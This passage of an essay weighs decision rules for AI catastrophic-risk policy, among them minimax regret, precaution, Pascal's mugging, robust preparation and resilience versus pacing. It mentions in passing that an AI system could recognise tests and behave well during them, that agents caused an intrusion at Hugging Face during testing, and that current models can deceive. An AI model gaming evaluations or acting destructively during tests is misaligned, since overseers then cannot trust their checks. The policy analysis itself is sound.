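Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. The drop would have to be both large and early. If a 20% risk per century lasted for ten more centuries, humanity would have only an 11% chance of reaching the safe period. The usual reason for hope is that well-controlled superintelligent systems might detect and prevent other dangers, so humanity would have to survive the risk from AI only once. But people would have to keep control of ever more capable systems indefinitely and stop anyone from using them to build new weapons. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous now needs a reason to expect that people will manage this.

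Governments may not need to decide how much weight a remote harm should get. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the case from future generations, because it would require people today to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. For AI, the strength of that claim depends on how much risk reduction the next dollar buys, which we can't learn from Bostrom's figures or Thorstad's model.

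## How should one decide when no probability can be defended?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone can justify one for an AI catastrophe. Decision theorists call such a situation *deep uncertainty*, or ambiguity, and have proposed rules for it that use a range of probabilities or none at all. In a simple choice between pausing AI development and proceeding, these rules tend to favour a pause. That can change if the analysis includes the possibility that the pause itself leads to disaster.

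### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds only red and black balls, in a proportion the player doesn't know. The player bets on a colour, draws a ball and wins a prize if the colours match. Many people would rather draw from the 50–50 urn, whichever colour they have to bet on.

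No single probability can explain this preference. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think that fewer than half the balls in the other urn are red. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they seem to think that fewer than half are black, and these can't both be true. They prefer the known urn because they dislike not knowing the proportion in the other.

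Some decision theorists consider this a mistake. Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player who tosses a coin to choose a colour has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the second urn contains. But a government can't escape its uncertainty about AI this way. If it tosses a coin to choose between pausing and proceeding, and the coin comes up "proceed", the unknown risk is as large as before.

### Three rules and one decision

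Suppose a government must decide whether to pause the development of the most capable AI systems. Pausing causes a loss of 10 whether AI is safe or dangerous. Proceeding causes no loss if AI is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 990 |

If the government had a probability it trusted, it could compare expected losses. The expected loss from proceeding is 1,000 times that probability, so pausing is better if the probability is above 1%.

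*Maximin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, replaces the single probability with a set of them. The government works out the expected cost of each option under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose highest expected cost is lowest. The rule reproduces the preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's experiment. If the second urn could contain anything from 0 to 100 red balls, the worst chance of winning with it is zero, compared with 50% for the known urn.

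If the set of probabilities for dangerous AI runs from 0.38% to 10%, the expected cost of proceeding lies between 3.8 and 100. Pausing costs 10, so the rule favours pausing, because it considers only the worst case for proceeding, which is always at the top of the range. A government that consulted fifty forecasters and included all their answers would therefore act on the highest estimate. It could reverse the result by leaving out every estimate above 0.9%, so the decision depends heavily on which forecasters it considers credible.

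*Minimax regret*, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the loss from the best option in the same circumstances. If the government pauses and AI is safe, its regret is 10. If it proceeds and AI is dangerous, it loses 1,000 and its regret is 990, because pausing would have limited the loss to 10. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is pausing. The government would still have to pause if the risk were one in a million, when the expected loss from proceeding would be only 0.001. The rule is therefore hard to accept for anyone with even a rough idea of the odds.

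Precautionary principles also favour the option with the least bad worst case, but the more careful versions do so only under certain conditions. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applies the principle only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and can't accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. He also counts only realistic outcomes. In the example, the principle favours pausing if a loss of 10 is easy to bear.

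Many people would dispute that the gains from AI matter little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of one a few years before a cure arrived. A patient in his father's position would care a great deal about the gains that a pause delays.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precautionary principles forbid every option, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. He accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but wants governments to consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

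### When the pause itself could be a disaster

Pausing might itself cause the disaster, for example if a less careful country builds a dangerous system first, or if AI would have helped stop a pandemic. In this third state, suppose pausing leads to a loss of 1,000 and proceeding leads to no loss.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | The pause backfires | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
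| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 |

Minimax regret now favours proceeding, however unlikely the third state is. The margin is only 10, so the rule would favour pausing again if the loss from a backfiring pause were 980 instead of 1,000, and nobody can estimate such losses that precisely.

Adding an option that nobody chooses can also reverse the result. Suppose the government could start a crash programme that brings a loss of 1,200 if AI is safe or the pause backfires, but a gain of 20 if AI is dangerous. The regret from proceeding when AI is dangerous then rises from 990 to 1,020. The largest regret from pausing is still 1,000 and the programme's is 1,200, so minimax regret now favours pausing, only because the government had the option of a programme it rejects.

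Expected value depends less on which possibilities are listed. If there is a 5% chance that AI is dangerous and a 1% chance that the pause backfires, pausing has an expected loss of 19.9 and proceeding 50. Pausing remains better until the chance of a backfire exceeds about 4%. Maximin expected utility, with estimates of the danger still ranging up to 10%, favors pausing until some credible estimate of the chance of a backfire exceeds about 9%. Gardiner's principle no longer recommends either option, because pausing can't guarantee an acceptable outcome.

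Even with a rule that avoids probabilities, a decision-maker who can't defend an exact number still has to judge which possibilities are realistic enough to consider. Someone could imagine that pausing AI development angers a hidden civilisation, causing a loss of a million. Minimax regret would then favour proceeding unless the government excluded that possibility, and the only good reason to exclude it is that it is wildly improbable.

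Both dangerous AI and a backfiring pause seem realistic enough to belong on the list. People who want to slow AI down and people who don't both take the risk of a backfiring pause seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) warns that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society brittle, because a leaked model or a failed safeguard could then do more damage.

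In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that its true value may be zero and that more research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison supports doing more research, but it is a poor argument for leaving misalignment off the list, because astronomers had good reason to take the 2% seriously until the measurements were in.

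### Do tiny probabilities of vast stakes take over?

Expected value has the opposite weakness: a very unlikely outcome can determine the decision if the stakes are high enough. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares the usual case for prioritising extinction risk with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that believing in God is rational even if God's existence is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Likewise, if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a minute chance of it outweighs every other problem.

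Nick Bostrom showed in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) that a tiny probability can decide an expected-value calculation even when the stakes are finite. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fabulous reward the next day. If Pascal gives the mugger a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of delivering, the mugger can promise something worth ten quadrillion wallets. The expected payoff is then ten wallets, so someone who maximises expected value should hand over the wallet. Pascal could refuse if his credence fell as fast as the promised reward grew, but it would have to keep falling at that rate however large the reward became.

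In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who don't do this will needlessly end up poor and close to death in cases like the mugging. His own threshold is about one in two quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day.

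Any such threshold makes the answer depend on how someone divides up a risk. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 700,000 per day. Under Buffon's threshold, a person could ignore that risk each day but not over the whole century.

Hayden Wilkinson defends acting on tiny probabilities in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Suppose someone can save one life for certain. It seems better to have a 99% chance of saving ten, and better still to have a 98% chance of saving a hundred. If each further step cuts the chance by a hundredth of its value and multiplies the lives saved by ten, the chance falls below one in ten billion after about 2,300 steps. Anyone who accepts every step has to prefer that tiny chance to saving one life for certain. To reject that conclusion, one has to hold that at some step no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, makes up for a slight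 drop in probability. Wilkinson thinks that is harder to accept than fanaticism. His argument remains uncomfortable even if one adopts Monton's proposal.

The debate has little bearing on a risk of 1% to 10%. A 1% chance is a hundred times Buffon's threshold and 20 trillion times Monton's, and people routinely insure their houses against smaller risks. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is well above anything these philosophers would ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is to the evidence behind such estimates, and would apply equally to an unsupported estimate of 40%.

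Some sceptics give tiny estimates. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study began with one in a billion. If only people now alive count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and ordinary health programmes easily outweigh it. The argument becomes a Pascal's mugging when someone multiplies that chance by 10¹⁶ or more future lives.

An individual's contribution can also be tiny even when the risk is not. If a billion dollars would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and smaller sums do proportionally as much, a donation of $1,000 lowers it by one chance in a billion. A donor who ignores such small chances would never give, though a million such donations could together make an obvious difference. Voters face the same problem, and most people don't think it makes voting irrational. The problem hardly arises for a government,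 which can run the whole programme.

### Policies that do tolerably well under many estimates

A government can look for a policy that does tolerably well across a wide range of risk estimates, instead of the best policy for one estimate. A policy is *robust* if it helps on balance whether the risk turns out to be negligible or high. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for the first condition, and one reader of their 2024 essay added the second.

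To see how robustness can help, suppose the government can also prepare by hardening computer networks, inspecting developers and setting up early-warning systems. Preparation costs 5 if AI is safe or if a pause would have backfired. If AI is dangerous, preparation reduces the total cost from 1,000 to 300. The table gives expected costs if a pause has a 1% chance of backfiring.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Proceed | Pause | Prepare |
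|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 19.9 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 20% | 200.0 | 19.9 | 64.0 |

Preparing is the best option at a probability of 1% and, barely, at 5%, and it is never the worst. It is also the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of 290. A government that can't choose between estimates of 0.1% and 5% therefore has a good reason to prepare.

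But the result depends on how much preparation reduces the damage. If it only lowers the loss from 1,000 to 900, because a very capable system gets past the defences, its expected loss at a 5% risk is 49.8, almost the same as doing nothing. Preparing would then give little protection if AI is dangerous, even though nobody would regret it if AI is safe. At a 20% risk, preparing has more than three times the expected loss of pausing, even if it works as hoped. Choosing a robust policy therefore requires a less precise risk estimate, but it still requires knowing how well the measures work.

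### Learning first, or learning too late

A government can also put off part of the decision until it knows more. Suppose a pause would not backfire and the risk is 5%, so that pausing means a loss of 10 and proceeding means an expected loss of 50. If a perfect test could reveal whether AI is dangerous, the government would pause only when necessary, and its expected loss would fall from 10 to 5% of 10, or 0.5. The test would be worth 9.5, nearly the whole loss from a pause.

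Real tests are imperfect. Suppose one detects 80% of dangerous systems and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. A government that pauses only after an alarm has an expected loss of 11.35, more than if it simply paused. Missed dangers account for 10 of this, from a 1% chance of losing 1,000. With this rate of false alarms, the test has to catch at least 83% of dangerous systems to be worth relying on. A system that recognises tests and behaves well in them could bring the actual detection rate below that.

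Waiting for information is most valuable when one of the choices is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point about nature in 1974. If a government dams a valley and later learns that the valley was precious, it can't restore the valley, but if it waits, it can still build the dam. By the same reasoning, governments should hesitate before allowing an AI release that developers can't undo. A pause is easier to reverse, but some of its harms are permanent too, because patients die while they wait for a treatment and a competitor may gain a lasting lead.

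If people wait until they understand the technology, they may no longer be able to do much about it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. AI models, by contrast, took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

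Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, cite a trend in which the length of the engineering tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles every seven months. At that rate, if a law takes two years to pass, the length will grow about elevenfold before it does. METR, which produced the data behind the trend, has measured faster growth since 2024.

The value of a pause also depends on what people get done during it. The first table is based on the assumption that pausing removes the whole danger. If pausing only halves the chance of disaster when AI is dangerous, the break-even risk rises from 1% to 2%. If nobody learns anything, the world bears the losses from the pause and then faces the same danger, so pausing is worse than proceeding in every state.

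Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have done little to make AI safer. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models show these behaviours, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He seems right about the models, but a pause in 2023 could also have given governments time to train inspectors and pass laws. He doesn't estimate how much an extra year would reduce the risk, and such an estimate would be as hard to defend as a probability of doom.

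Amodei also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the systems. Another reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explained why this makes estimates hard to use. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk if nobody acts and then see how much a deflection mission lowers it. AI has no such baseline, since companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a good product. A single p(doom) therefore doesn't show how much each policy would change the risk, which is what a government most needs to know.

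### Resilience or pacing?

Under deep uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their 2025 essay, explains that institutions will have to react to impacts nobody can foresee, and that relying on prediction gives false comfort.

Their programme in the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay has four groups of measures:

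- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government;
- direct defences, such as early warning, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools that help defenders find software flaws;
- spreading AI more widely through competition, published models and several regulators instead of one.

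They consider the first three groups "no regret" policies, useful whatever AI turns out to be. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would not recall models already published.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, rejects *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on published models. It argues that such limits worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but that AI has no equivalent. Freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so the paper reckons that restrictions would delay access by only months, and that governments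 would need ever harsher controls to keep them working. It doesn't rule out precaution, but argues that precaution needs a stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated, when it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or when a government bypasses normal lawmaking.

The case for resilience is strongest for misuse, the main subject of the 2026 essay. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps against a terrorist whether or not AI helped design the virus. The case is less convincing for loss of control. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a badly aligned system would fail early tests long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests fits that argument, but the intrusion into Hugging Face does not, because the agents did the damage during the tests. Resilience also depends on society being able to recover,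 which an existential catastrophe would prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect layers of defence to stop a misaligned system well before that point. A reader who doubts this will put the harm from dangerous AI under their programme nearer to 900 than 300.

*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting progress. Amodei argues for it by citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. His November essay outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s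 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that his company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to check his evidence but not to dismiss it.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, don't claim to know whether AI will soon automate its own development, or whether this would be as dangerous as many AI company employees fear. They want the government to prepare now for a slowdown it may never need, by monitoring automated AI research, improving ways to verify agreements, and investing in resilience. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If developers reached that threshold, they would shift people and computers to safety research and to practical uses of existing AI. Fist and Khan expect that without such preparation, a frightened public would push politicians into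 cruder measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres.

Thresholds allow people to agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a rule would pause AI research if it reached a certain threshold, and the pause would do 10 units of harm. A sceptic who sees only a 2% chance of ever reaching the threshold expects the rule to do 0.2 units of harm. Someone who thinks the threshold is near expects the rule to bring the pause they want. The hard part is choosing a threshold that developers will reach before the danger arrives and can't avoid by relabelling their work. Fist and Khan also want to extend America's lead to gain time for managing the risk, but a reader objected that this probably means accelerating the work they may later need to slow.

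Both programmes include transparency, better-informed officials, incident reporting or monitoring, and stronger defences. Even Narayanan and Kapoor consider testing before release a fairly modest intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree with the advocates of pacing mostly about how fast AI will advance and spread. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and reach abilities that make their reassurances irrelevant. If that is right, a resilience programme that takes fifteen years comes too late, and even a slowdown of a few months could be valuable. If AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, society has time to adapt, and slowing development mainly delays the benefits.

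Resilience and pacing both need governments that can act. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States has done little to build resilience, because it requires many agencies and lawmakers to cooperate. Pacing also requires rival countries to cooperate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". According to The Indian Express, Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. If only the more careful developers slow down, the pause could backfire, as in the third state of the example. The case for pacing therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can verify that the others are slowing down too.
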